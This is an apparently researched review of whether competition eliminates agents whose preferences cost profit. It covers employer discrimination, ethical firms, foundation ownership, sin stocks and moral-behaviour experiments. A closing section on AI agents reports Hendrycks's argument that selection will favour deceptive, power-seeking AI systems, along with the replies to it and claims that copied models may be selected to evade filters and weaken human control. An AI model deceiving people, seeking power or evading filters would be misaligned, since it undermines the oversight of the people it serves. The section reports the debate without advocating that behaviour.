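Imitation can undermine these results in another way. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, newcomers can invade any population that behaves inefficiently if they copy its behaviour when they meet its members but cooperate with each other. For example, in a population of firms with a bias of 0.2, each firm earns 0.08. Newcomers could produce 0.4 when they meet one of these firms, also earning 0.08, but produce 0.25 when they meet each other, earning 0.125. Their loyalty to each other is itself a non-profit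 preference, since either partner could raise its profit to 0.141 by cheating. But this strategy is more complicated than a simple bias, and the cost of learning and carrying it out may protect the original population.

In Ao and Wu's model, defectors cannot pass as committed cooperators, but cooperative preferences still decline. People choose an AI agent to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, and everyone can recognise one restricted kind of agent that cannot defect. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. Some people are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate if they expect the same in return. If they make up 40% of the population and nobody can commit, everyone defects and earns 1. When the restricted agents become available, 70% of conditional cooperators adopt one. Conditional cooperators then earn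 1.31 on average, but selfish people earn 2.12 because they can see whom to exploit. The share of conditional cooperators falls to one sixth, at which point nobody uses the restricted agents.

In this model, poorer visibility slows the decline. If people recognise the restricted agents only 80% of the time, the share of conditional cooperators stops falling at 21% instead of 17%. A visible preference helps the firm that loves output because its rival produces less in response, but here visibility also lets selfish people see when they can defect safely.

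The outcome can change if people are allowed to refuse to play. In one equilibrium, everybody, including selfish people, uses a restricted agent and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't. They all earn 3, so selection against conditional cooperators stops. Other equilibria still favour selfish people, so the right to refuse allows cooperative preferences to last but doesn't guarantee that they will.

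## Evidence from discrimination by employers and buyers

An employer who turns away good workers because of their race or sex gives up profit, whether he dislikes them (a preference) or underrates them (a wrong belief). Discrimination is therefore the closest thing to a real test of whether competition eliminates the first kind of employer but spares the second.

### Becker's argument and its conditions

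Becker set out the argument in 1957. By his definition, a person with a taste for discrimination must "act as if he were willing to pay something" to deal with some people instead of others (quoted in Pager 2016, *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*).

Suppose a town has 100 workshops with one job each, and 100 workers who each produce goods worth $200 a day. Twenty of the workers belong to a minority. Five owners care only about profit, while the other 95 would each pay up to $10 a day to avoid employing a minority worker. The five can employ only five of the 20 minority workers, so 15 prejudiced owners have to employ the rest, and they will do so only if minority workers cost at least $10 a day less. If minority workers earn $150 a day and majority workers earn $160, the five unprejudiced owners and the 15 prejudiced owners who employ minority workers each make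 $50 a day, while the other 80 owners each make $40.

An unprejudiced owner can now profit by adding jobs and offering minority workers a little more than $150. Once the five have added 15 jobs in total, they can employ all 20 minority workers, and competition between them closes the wage gap. Pager quotes Kenneth Arrow's 1973 conclusion that in the long run "only the least discriminatory firms survive".

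The example supports a weaker conclusion, that competition eliminates the wage gap but can leave the prejudice in place. After the gap has closed, a prejudiced owner who employs only majority workers pays the same wages as everybody else. His prejudice no longer costs him anything, so selection against him stops. It would have cost him nothing from the start if more than 20 of the 100 owners had been unprejudiced. Lepage (2020), in *Endogenous Learning and the Persistence of Employer Biases in the Labor Market*, points out that Becker's model produces a wage gap only if the prejudiced share of employers is at least as large as the majority's share of workers.

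Even that depends on unprejudiced owners being able to expand. Becker's argument works best with constant returns to scale, where a workshop of twice the size makes twice as much. If a second worker in a cramped workshop would produce only $145 a day, none of the five would hire one at $150. The gap would then last until other unprejudiced people opened workshops, and it could last indefinitely if they couldn't get a licence or a loan.

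For competition to eliminate discrimination, the prejudice must also belong to the owners. If customers pay $10 a day less for the goods a minority worker makes, an owner who cares only about profit will pay that worker $10 less, and competition will preserve the gap. If majority workers demand extra pay to work beside minority workers, owners can avoid the expense by running separate workshops, so the groups are segregated but earn equal wages. Pager lists further obstacles economists have proposed, such as segregated networks, poor information and the cost of replacing staff.

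A prejudiced owner may also be content with $40 a day. Lepage notes that such firms can stay in the market on lower profits, and discrimination then fades only because unprejudiced firms grow faster.

### How bad luck can stop an employer from learning

Lepage (2024), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, considers employers who have no dislike of any group. They know how productive one group of workers is but are unsure about the other, which they learn about by hiring. An employer who has good luck with the unfamiliar group hires more of its members and soon corrects any excessive optimism, but one who has bad luck hires fewer and so gets less of the information that would correct her pessimism.

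Suppose that workers in both groups produce $200 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $30, and that minority workers cost $150 a day and majority workers $158. An employer at first expects minority workers to produce $200, and she gives that expectation the same weight as the output of one hire. Her first two minority workers produce $170 each, so she now expects (200 + 170 + 170)/3 = $180 from the next. About 8% of employers would see an average this low or lower from their first two. She expects to make $30 a day from a third minority worker and $42 from a majority worker.

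Trying a third minority worker could still be worthwhile, because if her estimate is wrong she could make $8 a day more from then on. But that worker would have to produce more than $228 to change her mind, and she puts the chance of that at about one in twelve. Economists call this choice between a safe option and an uncertain one a *one-armed bandit* problem. Under the standard solution, she stops hiring from the minority if her discount factor is 0.9 per hire, the value in Lepage's simulations, but tries a third worker if it is 0.95.

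In the full model, the minority wage adjusts until just enough employers are willing to hire from the minority. In each period, some employers who were only just willing have bad luck and stop, so the wage falls to attract others. Lepage proves that the wage settles below what minority workers produce. If a quarter of all workers belong to the minority, a quarter of employers end up hiring them and learn how productive they are, while the rest underrate them permanently.

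Lepage simulated a market in which employers who underrate the minority make less money, and in which 2% of employers leave in each period and are replaced by new ones. A wage gap persisted even when mistaken employers were 25% more likely to leave than others and newcomers had accurate expectations on average. The gap was larger when newcomers adopted the average opinion of existing employers, although mistaken employers were then twice as likely to leave. There would be enough new employers to hire the whole minority at equal wages only if turnover were very high.

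This is a reason to expect wrong beliefs to outlast tastes. Selection removes mistaken employers faster than others, but some new employers who start out with accurate beliefs have bad luck and become mistaken too. In the model, a taste for discrimination would persist only if new employers brought it with them.

### Evidence that employers learn this way

Lepage also tested the mechanism in an online labour market, which the *Online Appendix for "Experience-based Discrimination"* describes. Workers solved puzzles by finding two differences between two squares of letters. Other participants acted as employers and hired one worker in each of 15 rounds, either from a group of 150 or from a group of 50. Employers earned more when the worker they hired had solved more puzzles.

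In the main version, 297 employers hired from the smaller group eight times on average. If the first of these workers solved fewer than nine puzzles, the larger group's average, the employer later made about 0.6 fewer hires from the smaller group, and her final estimate of that group's productivity was about half a puzzle lower. A bad result had less effect on employers who had already hired several members of the group. In another version, employers received a bonus worth two solved puzzles whenever they hired from the smaller group, and a bad first hire no longer affected later hiring. This fits the theory, since the bonus gave employers a reason to keep hiring from the group after a disappointment.

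Tastes may also have played a part. Employers who gave more prejudiced answers to six questions about race hired less from the smaller group, even though it was identified only by a letter. Their final estimates weren't noticeably less accurate than other employers'. The experiment had no wages or bankruptcies, so it tests how employers learn but not how competition would affect them.

Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, found the same pattern in the records of a large American retailer, where more than 27,000 managers hired staff for their own departments between 2009 and 2016. Staff turnover is expensive in retail, so an early departure is usually a bad result for the manager. Managers whose black hires left early hired fewer black workers later. First experiences alone reduced later black hiring by 7.3%, or about 1,000 hires a year across the company.

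Prejudiced managers might have driven their first black workers away, which would produce the same correlation. Benson and Lepage argue that such managers would also have been slow to hire their first black worker and would have kept losing black workers quickly, but the data showed neither pattern. After a bad experience, a manager's later black hires were less likely to leave early, as expected if the manager had become choosier. Managers also ignored the experiences of other managers in the same store, which were free information that could have corrected their impressions.

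These mistakes persist at one of the largest employers in the United States. Competition between retailers can affect the managers only through their superiors, who may not notice a thousand missing hires among hundreds of thousands.

### When newcomers know no better

In Lepage's model, one new employer replaces each employer that leaves. If anyone could enter, new employers might keep arriving until no profit remained in hiring underpaid minority workers. *The Persistence of Discrimination Under Competition* (Etienne, 2026) adds free entry to a model in which employers learn from their own hires. In this model, if employers and workers find each other without delay or expense, entry closes the wage gap as long as employers learn at all.

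The result changes if finding workers takes time and setting up a firm costs money. Newcomers who don't discriminate know as little about minority workers as existing firms do, which limits their profit advantage. Suppose a well-informed newcomer would make $2,000 a year more than her rivals. If her ignorance halves this advantage and entry costs the equivalent of $1,500 a year, she stays out. Etienne finds that entry then fails to close the gap even if each hire reveals a lot about the group. With parameters chosen to match the American labour market, minority workers' expected incomes are 6–15% lower.

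This supports the second half of the proposition, since wrong beliefs persist under free entry in a fairly realistic labour market. But the employers in Etienne's model have tastes as well as beliefs, and tastes cause most of the welfare loss. Ignorance about minority workers keeps competition from eliminating the effects of either. The proposition as a whole fits neither case, because entry closes the gap when there are no frictions, and both tastes and wrong beliefs continue to do harm when there are.

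Confirmation bias, like frictions, can keep employers from learning. Ruzzier and Woo (2023) model employers with this bias, who give too little weight to evidence against what they already believe. These employers never fully correct their wrong beliefs, so wage discrimination persists.

### Rice buyers with and without rivals

The clearest field evidence on discriminatory preferences comes from Bangladesh. In *Market Competition and Discrimination*, Zenou, Siddique and Vlassopoulos (2020) recruited professional rice buyers as judges in a rice competition. The researchers labelled each sample with a farmer's name, chosen at random to suggest either the ethnic majority or a minority. The buyers rated each sample's quality and stated how much they would pay for it.

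Buyers rated the rice equally good under both kinds of name, but local buyers, who face little competition in their own villages, offered 2.7% less for rice with a minority name. Wholesale buyers, who face fierce competition, offered the same for both. A second experiment and a survey found no difference between the two kinds of buyer in their taste for discrimination, and according to the published version by Siddique, Vlassopoulos and Zenou (2023), both kinds are prejudiced against minority farmers.

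The equal quality ratings make it unlikely that the local buyers underrated the minority's rice, so the result supports Becker's view that competition stops people from acting on a prejudice. But contrary to the first half of the proposition, the prejudiced wholesalers are still in business, and they are still prejudiced. A wholesaler who bids $97.30 for rice that his rivals would buy for $100 gets none, so he bids what they bid. Minority farmers benefit as much as if he had gone bankrupt.

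Local buyers may also profit from paying minority farmers less. If a farmer has nowhere else to sell, a buyer who offers him 2.7% less and still gets the rice makes a larger profit. The buyer may have learnt to bargain harder with people who have fewer alternatives, which a buyer without any prejudice could also do. The researchers also couldn't assign buyers to villages or wholesale markets at random, so village and wholesale buyers may differ in other ways.

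### Do firms that discriminate fail sooner?

Two studies followed firms over time to see which ones closed. *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (Weber and Zulehner, 2009) tracked 29,935 new firms in Austria, where women earned about 12% less in 2003–2005 than men with similar education, experience and types of job. The quarter of firms with the lowest share of women in their first year, relative to their industry's average, closed about 18 months earlier than firms in the middle. This is a large difference, since median survival was 6.25 years. Firms with unusually high shares of women survived as long as those in the middle.

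A rough calculation shows how avoiding hiring women could hurt a firm so much. Suppose women are as productive as men but cost 12% less, and a firm's share of women is 20 percentage points below its rivals'. Its wage bill is then about 2.5% higher. If wages take up 60% of revenue and the rivals make a profit of 5% of revenue, the firm earns about 30% less profit than they do.

The share of women is only a rough measure of prejudice, because an unprejudiced employer with five workers could easily hire four men by chance. Weber and Zulehner found a stronger effect when they looked only at firms with at least ten workers, as one would expect if the measure works better in larger firms. They also used regional and industry differences in how many women were being hired at the time to see what happens when firms employ few women because few are available. These estimates were in the same direction,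 but some were very imprecise. The published version, Weber and Zulehner (2014), adds that competition in an industry speeds up the exit of firms with few women.

Pager measured discrimination directly. In 2004, teams of young men with matched but fictitious CVs applied for jobs at 170 businesses in New York. White applicants got a callback or an offer 31% of the time, Latinos 25% and black applicants 15%. Pager traced 139 of the employers in a business database and classed 33 as having discriminated against the black applicant. By 2010, after the financial crisis, 36% of those 33 had closed, compared with 17% of the rest.

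The difference is statistically significant and remains about as large after adjusting for size, sales and industry. But the 36% represents only 12 of 33 businesses. If four of those 12 had stayed open, the rate would have been 24%, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Pager also cautions that discrimination may not have caused the closures. Employers who hire on gut feeling may also invest and manage their money that way, which could have ruined them even if discrimination cost them nothing.

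### Deregulation and wage gaps

Sandra Black and Philip Strahan studied how wages changed after deregulation exposed American banks to new rivals. In 2001 they reported that men's wages in banking had fallen by about 12% after deregulation and women's by only about 3%, and that women's share of management jobs had risen. Before deregulation, banks had apparently shared their extra profits mainly with men.

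Ross Levine, Alexey Levkov and Yona Rubinstein studied how the same reforms affected other industries, where easier credit helped new firms start. They found that the unexplained part of the wage gap between black and white workers narrowed, especially in states where racial prejudice was stronger. Weber and Zulehner review earlier studies of competition and discrimination against women and report that all of them found less discrimination where competition was stronger.

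Wage studies are hard to interpret because, as Pager points out, many things affect relative wages, including who takes which jobs, and these can change when an industry is deregulated. A narrower wage gap also doesn't show whether discriminating firms closed, changed their behaviour or lost the profits that had paid for discrimination. The fall in men's wages at banks is easiest to explain by banks having less profit to share with employees, which could happen without any prejudiced bankers leaving the industry.

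Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske tested whether markets select against discriminating employers, in a study Pager describes. Manufacturing plants with more women were more profitable, particularly those with market power, as Becker's argument implies. But they didn't grow faster over the next five years, and market selection depends on higher profits leading to faster growth. Discriminating plants also weren't more likely to change owners. Pager suggests that five years may be too short, but this is the one study that measured both profits and growth.

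### Did competition remove a taste or a mistake?

Even where competition clearly reduces discrimination, it may be correcting or removing mistaken employers instead of prejudiced ones. Researchers often conclude that employers are prejudiced against a group if it gets lower offers than another group that performs equally well. Bohren and colleagues show that this conclusion is valid only if employers know how well the groups perform.

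Bohren and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an experiment in which 589 people took a 50-question maths quiz. Another 577 people acted as employers and stated the most they would pay to hire each of 20 quiz-takers. They saw details such as nationality, sex and age, but not scores. Employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. Under the usual test, this would count as evidence of a dislike of Americans. But employers had also reported their expectations of each group, and they wrongly expected the Indians to do much better. Once Bohren and colleagues allowed for this mistake, any remaining dislike was of Indians.

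The results for women were just as misleading. Women scored much lower than men but got only slightly lower offers, which would be taken as a dislike of men under the usual test. Much of the discrepancy came from employers underestimating the difference in scores. When employers learned the true averages, they changed their offers to ten more workers in the direction those averages implied.

Few earlier studies could have caught such a mistake, since only six of the 105 papers that Bohren and colleagues reviewed had measured beliefs.

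The studies of firm survival and deregulation have the same gap. Weber and Zulehner present their results as a test of Becker's theory of prejudice, but the employers in their model have what this report calls wrong beliefs, because they are mistaken about costs. An employer with a prejudice of *d* adds *d* to every woman's wage and subtracts it from every man's. If women cost $150 a day, men cost $158 and *d* is $10, he thinks a woman will cost him $160 and a man $148. He hires men, makes less profit than he expected, and may eventually close.

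The Austrian firms that survived also hired more women over time, especially the firms that had started with very few. Mistaken employers would do this after discovering how productive women are, but prejudiced employers might do it too, once they discovered how much their prejudice was costing them. The data are consistent with most of the closed firms having had mistaken employers, which would be evidence against the claim that markets spare agents with wrong beliefs, and also with most having had prejudiced ones, which would support the claim that markets eliminate agents with non-profit preferences.

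Temporary hiring quotas could help distinguish mistaken employers from prejudiced ones. A quota forces mistaken employers to collect information they had avoided, so they should keep hiring from the group after the quota ends, while prejudiced employers should return to their old habits. Etienne's model implies that the effect of a temporary quota on beliefs takes about seven years to halve. Lepage cites two studies of affirmative action that found lasting improvements. This is consistent with employers correcting wrong beliefs, but working with members of the group could also have made employers dislike them less.

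Giving employers accurate information is a quicker test, but it works only if prejudice doesn't affect how they use the information. *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022) reports an experiment in which employers' responses to facts about the productivity of black and white workers depended on the employers' implicit biases. An employer may keep a low opinion of a group because he dislikes the group, and the test would then class his wrong belief as a taste.

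## Firms, nonprofits and investors that give up profit

The Austrian and New York studies could not show whether the employers who closed were prejudiced or mistaken. Charitable foundations and ethical investors are easier to classify, because they usually state what they want besides profit.

A preference can become less visible in a market in two ways. Suppose that 40 of 100 shoe factories refuse to employ children, and ten years later only 20 refuse. If the other 20 went bankrupt, the cause was *selection*, meaning that owners with the preference lost market share. If all 40 owners stayed in business but half of them now employ children, the cause was *erosion*, meaning that the same owners act on their preference less. The children are equally badly off in both cases, but an owner who gave in may still dislike child labour and might stop using it if she could afford to. Giving in also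 protects her from selection, since her preference no longer reduces her profit. The Bangladeshi rice wholesalers, who were prejudiced but bid the same for everybody's rice, fit the pattern of erosion.

Most of the evidence on morals and markets is about whether markets erode morals, but only evidence on selection bears directly on the claim that markets remove agents with non-profit preferences.

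### Preferences that earn back their cost

In a 1996 chapter, *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive in a Competitive Environment?*, the economist Robert Frank argued that socially responsible firms can survive if other people reward them for it. According to the University at Buffalo's *Reading Guide #34*, one of the chapter's main concepts is the commitment problem, which arises when someone would gain from making a binding promise but will later have a reason to break it.

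Suppose a worker can spend $3,000 worth of effort learning a skill that is useful only to her employer and raises her output by $10,000. The employer promises her a $5,000 bonus for learning it. Once she has the skill, he makes more money by refusing to pay the bonus, so a worker who expects him to be selfish won't learn it. An employer she trusts to keep his word even at a loss makes $5,000, while the selfish one makes nothing. Frank applied similar reasoning to managers, customers and subcontractors.

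He also argued that responsible firms can win loyal customers, and that they can hire good staff for less because people will give up some pay for work they are proud of. If 50 employees each accept $2,000 a year less, the firm has an extra $100,000 a year to spend on cleaner production.

Customers and employees can bear this cost indefinitely if they pay for it by consuming less, as the generous owners and traders do in the earlier theorems. If they cover all of a firm's extra cost, the firm doesn't fall behind its competitors either.

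But a firm that recovers the full cost isn't giving up profit, and an owner who cared only about money would copy it if he could. Some evidence suggests that responsible conduct often pays in this way. *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive Competition* reports that firms that match their employees' donations to charity have higher labour productivity and are more likely to appear in a list of the 100 best companies to work for. The correlation with productivity might arise because productive firms can afford such schemes. Flammer (2015) found that American manufacturers increased their socially responsible activities after tariff cuts exposed them to foreign competition, as one would expect if they used these activities to stand out from their rivals.

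In Glaeser and Shleifer's (2001) model, entrepreneurs can have business reasons to choose nonprofit status even without a tax advantage. Customers often can't prove in court that, for example, a nursing home gave poor care. An owner who can't pocket the savings has less reason to cut corners, so customers trust her more. The survival of nonprofit organisations is therefore weak evidence that generous owners survive.

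### When rivals cut costs by behaving badly

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, was more pessimistic about the short run. He assumed that ethical conduct is a normal good, meaning people choose more of it as their incomes rise. When competitors cut costs by behaving unethically, prices fall, which lowers an ethical owner's income and leads her to behave less ethically.

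Suppose a factory owner earns $100,000 a year and would give up at most a tenth of her income to avoid employing children. Employing them would save her $8,000, so she refuses. Her rivals then start to employ children, the price of shoes falls, and her income drops to $60,000. She would now give up at most $6,000, which is less than the $8,000 she could save, so she employs children too. This outcome is called erosion. If the lower price instead leaves her unable to cover her costs, she closes, which is called selection. Shleifer allows for both outcomes.

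He also applies the argument to corruption, where the effect depends on the kind of bribe. An importer who bribes a customs officer to reduce his tariff has lower costs than an honest rival, so the practice spreads. A bribe for a permit to which the importer is already entitled raises his costs, and he has a reason to report it. But such bribes can still spread through selection among officials. Where senior officials auction off government jobs, honest candidates can't afford them, because they won't collect the bribes that would cover the price.

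Capital markets can also put honest firms at a disadvantage when investors hold mistaken beliefs. During the technology boom, companies that exaggerated their earnings had higher share prices, so they could raise money cheaply and buy other companies with their own shares. An honest firm risked being one of the companies bought.

Shleifer does not expect the market to correct these problems soon, because most buyers want cheap shoes and don't care who made them. He expects persuasion to work best on firms and institutions with money to spare, such as Nike, whose brand lets it charge more, and universities with large endowments. He is optimistic about the long run, however, because competition raises incomes, and people with higher incomes will pay more for ethical conduct, as consumers and through government enforcement.

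This optimism is easier to justify if the damage so far has been erosion, meaning that owners gave up their principles when they were poor but stayed in business. Those owners can return to their principles once they are rich. If selection has removed them, the recovery has to come from customers, voters or new owners.

Other theorists dispute that competition has this effect in general. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) find that intense competition doesn't crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences. Profitable suppliers behave as before, although competition may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and nonprofits. In *Competition and Misconduct*, Thanassoulis (2023) finds that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by moving into niches, or if misconduct provokes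 an emotional reaction.

### Owners who value output

Darius Lakdawalla and Tomas Philipson report in *Nonprofit Production and Competition* that industries with a significant nonprofit presence, such as health care and education, account for more than a fifth of American economic activity. In the same paper, they argue that earlier economists had failed to distinguish a preference for something other than profit from nonprofit legal status. Their later theory, in *The nonprofit sector and industry performance* (2006), implies that nonprofit firms have a competitive advantage over for-profit firms.

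The advantage comes from the owner valuing output itself, as when a doctor wants to treat as many patients as possible. If each treatment is worth $2 to her in satisfaction, she expands until the cost of one more treatment equals the price plus $2. A profit maximiser whose costs were $2 lower per treatment would make the same choice.

An example shows how this can displace profit-seekers. Suppose each clinic uses $1,000 of capital, which could earn 5%, or $50 a year, elsewhere. A clinic's yearly cost is $100, including that $50, plus the square of the number of treatments. A profit-seeker breaks even at a price of $20 per treatment. The table compares her with the owner who values output and with an owner who adds $2 to the cost of each treatment by paying staff more than the market wage.

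| Owner | Treatments at a price of $20 | Return at $20 | Treatments at a price of $18 | Return at $18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks profit | 10 | 5.0% | 9 | 3.1% |
| Values output | 11 | 4.9% | 10 | 3.0% |
| Pays higher wages | 9 | 3.1% | 8 | 1.4% |

If the owners who value output can together treat every patient, they keep opening clinics until the price falls to $18. They then earn $30 on their capital and get satisfaction worth $20, which together match the $50 they could earn elsewhere. Profit-seekers leave because their return is only 3.1%. If there are too few of these output-valuing owners to treat every patient, profit-seekers remain and the price stays at $20.

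The same $2 per treatment reduces profit by very different amounts for the two kinds of unusual owner. At a price of $20, the owner who values output gives up only $1 a year, because producing slightly too much costs little, as in the two-firm example. The owner who pays higher wages gives up $19, because she pays the extra $2 on every treatment. She also has the smallest clinic. To win customers from profit-seekers as the first owner does, she would have to get more than $2 of satisfaction from the wages she pays for each treatment, and she would still earn less.

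Owners who value output can dominate hospitals for generations while their share of all wealth tends to zero. At a price of $18, they treat all the patients, but their capital earns 3% while the profit-seekers who left earn 5% elsewhere. If everyone reinvests all their returns, the ratio of the owners' wealth to the profit-seekers' halves about every 36 years. At $20, it would take more than 700 years to halve. Donations can make up the difference in returns, as can greater patience among the owners if the profit-seekers spend part of their returns.

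### Companies owned by foundations

Some large companies, including Bosch, Tata and Rolex, belong to foundations. Such a foundation has no owners who can demand dividends, and its main goal is usually to preserve the company. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies between 2003 and 2012.

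They estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond the age of 40, compared with 10% of others. Part of this gap arises because founders typically give a company to a foundation some 30 years after starting it, so companies that fail young never have the chance to become foundation-owned. But among companies that reached 30, about 30% of the foundation-owned ones had gone by 60, compared with 80% of the others. These are losses of about 1.2% and 5.2% a year. Even these figures may overstate the advantage of foundation ownership, since a company given to a foundation at age 50 couldn't have failed at 40.

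Thomsen and colleagues make a more cautious comparison by following companies from year to year and adjusting for size, profitability and industry. They estimate that foundation ownership lowers the odds that a company closes or disappears in a merger by about 36%. The reduction relative to family-owned companies is about 28% and isn't statistically significant.

Foundation-owned companies may last longer partly because they rely less on borrowing. Equity, the part of a company's assets not financed by borrowing, averaged 52% at foundation-owned companies and 42% at others. This fits Dutta and Radner's result that firms last longer if they keep large reserves. However, Thomsen and colleagues point out that founders may choose a foundation because their company already suits long-term ownership.

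The Danish study measures selection, but like Dutta and Radner's model it counts companies instead of wealth. Foundation-owned companies have about the same accounting profitability as listed companies with ordinary investors, but they take less risk and grow more slowly. In Germany, Draheim and Franke (2017) found that foundation-owned firms employ more labour than similar firms, pay about the same wages and perform slightly worse financially. The survival of foundation-owned companies is good evidence that a preference for keeping a company alive keeps it alive, but much weaker evidence about preferences that raise costs.

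Foundations may also care about things other than profit. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a comparison across 28 countries in which foundation-owned firms scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings while remaining financially competitive. If that is right, either the better conduct costs little or something else about these firms offsets the cost.

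### Investors who avoid certain shares

Investors who refuse to own tobacco companies knowingly limit their choices, and stock market data can be used to estimate how much money they give up. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, studied American companies that produced alcohol, tobacco or gambling. Institutions held about 23% of these companies' shares, compared with 28% at similar companies. Pension funds and universities were among the institutions that held less, but mutual funds and independent investment advisers (including hedge funds) did not avoid the shares.

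From 1965 to 2006, the shunned shares returned about 0.26% a month more than shares in comparable companies, after adjustment for standard risk factors. A second method gave 0.29%. Without tobacco, the difference was 0.21% a month, or about 2.5% a year. Hong and Kacperczyk argue that other investors had too little money to buy the cheap shares until the difference disappeared. Part of the extra return compensates for the risk of lawsuits.

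Later work casts doubt on whether avoiding sin stocks itself lowers an investor's returns. In *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi found that two newer risk factors, based on companies' profitability and investment, fully explain sin stocks' higher returns. If so, an investor could avoid tobacco at little cost by buying other companies with similar profitability and investment.

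Even if the difference is real, most ethical investors lose very little. Suppose the shunned shares make up 2% of the market and return 3% a year more than the rest. An investor who leaves them out gives up 0.06% a year, so after a century she has about 94% of what she would have had with them. If few investors avoid tobacco, its shares are hardly cheaper than others, so avoiding them costs next to nothing. If the price effect is proportional to the avoiders' fraction of total wealth, that fraction still tends to zero, but each halving takes about twice as long as the last.

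Other ethical investments cost investors much more. Hong and Kacperczyk cite an estimate that an investor who chooses only among socially responsible mutual funds can lose the equivalent of 0.3% a month, and more than 1% a month if she believes that some fund managers have real skill. In *Impact Investing* (2021), Brad Barber, Adair Morse and Ayako Yasuda found that venture capital funds with both social and financial aims earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than ordinary ones. They estimated that investors knowingly accepted returns 2.5 to 3.7 points lower. After roughly 25 years, an investor who gives up 3 points a year has half of what she would otherwise have had.

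These studies measure the strength of selection but not its result. The only figure on the result is the share of professionally managed American assets with some social screen, which was about 12% in 2001 and had been fairly constant since the mid-1990s. A cost of 0.06% a year would have no visible effect over so short a period, and new money could have hidden a larger effect.

### Morals in laboratory markets

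Experimenters can observe erosion more directly by giving people the same moral choice with and without a market. In an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, participants could either save a mouse or take money and let it die. Fewer were willing to save the mouse when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) reproduced this pattern but attributed it to repetition, because participants in the market had made the decision many times and people who decided repeatedly without a market also became less moral.

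In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao set up a market in which sellers could offer a cheap product that harmed a third person or a more expensive one that reduced the harm. Many Swiss buyers and sellers kept choosing the less harmful product, and buyers paid more for it. Stronger competition between sellers did not generally change this. The harmful product was significantly more common in Chinese markets, although Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others outside the market. In both countries, people showed less concern as buyers than when they made a comparable choice on their own. The paper's entry in FORRT's online collection of replications lists one successful replication, which found that buyers and sellers cared only slightly less when the harm was spread over many people.

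This experiment measures erosion, since no seller could go bankrupt and no investor could move money to a more profitable seller. But the higher price also matters for selection, because a seller who recovers the extra cost from buyers has no disadvantage against a seller of the harmful product. This is Frank's argument about loyal customers.

Because results in this field depend so much on how experimenters set up the choice, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to design their own tests. They received 95 designs and ran 45 online, randomly assigning 18,123 participants to a design and to a competitive or non-competitive version of it. In one design, participants received £0.10 for each puzzle they reported solving. In the competitive version, they got another £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival, which gave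 them an extra reason to lie. In another design, participants positioned sliders and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. In the competitive version, the best of 25 at the slider task won £10.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by about 0.09 standard deviations. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, this moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. Huber and colleagues also measured only erosion, because their participants took part in a single session and nobody's market share could shrink from one period to the next.

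Results varied between designs by more than chance could explain. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single experiment of this size, with a design picked at random, could easily find anything from a fall of 0.48 standard deviations to a rise of 0.31. Among the half of the designs that other teams rated most highly, they found no clear evidence of an average effect. All the participants also competed with strangers online for small sums, whereas Shleifer's factory owner gives in because her income has fallen by $40,000.

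## Models of economies in which AI agents multiply

Firms grow by hiring people, who bring their own preferences. An AI agent's operator can instead copy it, along with its preferences, as many times as the available computing power allows. If the agents that do best are copied most, selection could act on their preferences much faster than on those of human owners.

### Does selection act on AI agents at all?

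The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection applies to AI systems. The biologist Richard Lewontin had shown that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how many descendants they leave, and descendants resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three, because developers build many different systems and reuse the features of the successful ones. He predicted that companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents, and that these "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints" (quoted in Boudry and Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*, 2024).

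Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion. Dogs meet the conditions too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from mating. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Competition between developers need not change this, since airlines also compete, and flying became safer because passengers and regulators demanded it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy.

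This reply applies to fewer preferences than it seems to. If customers pay for obedient agents, then obedience is profitable, just as responsible conduct is profitable for a firm whose customers reward it. Breeding can therefore spread a preference that buyers share, but it doesn't protect one that costs money and that no buyer wants. Boudry and Friederich also point out that breeders may want a dangerous animal, as armies might want lethal AI systems.

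*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. Müller and colleagues think the comparison with animal breeding is too reassuring. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that breeders selected animals for traits that left people in control, whereas developers will select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which may erode control. Müller and colleagues add that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if the developer selected for docility, a platform may then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries may select for offensive capability.

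In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many people with different aims is still breeding, as it was when the separate decisions of thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. He says the same of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents produce successors. He notes that chess programs now play far better than grandmasters and are no harder to control than before.

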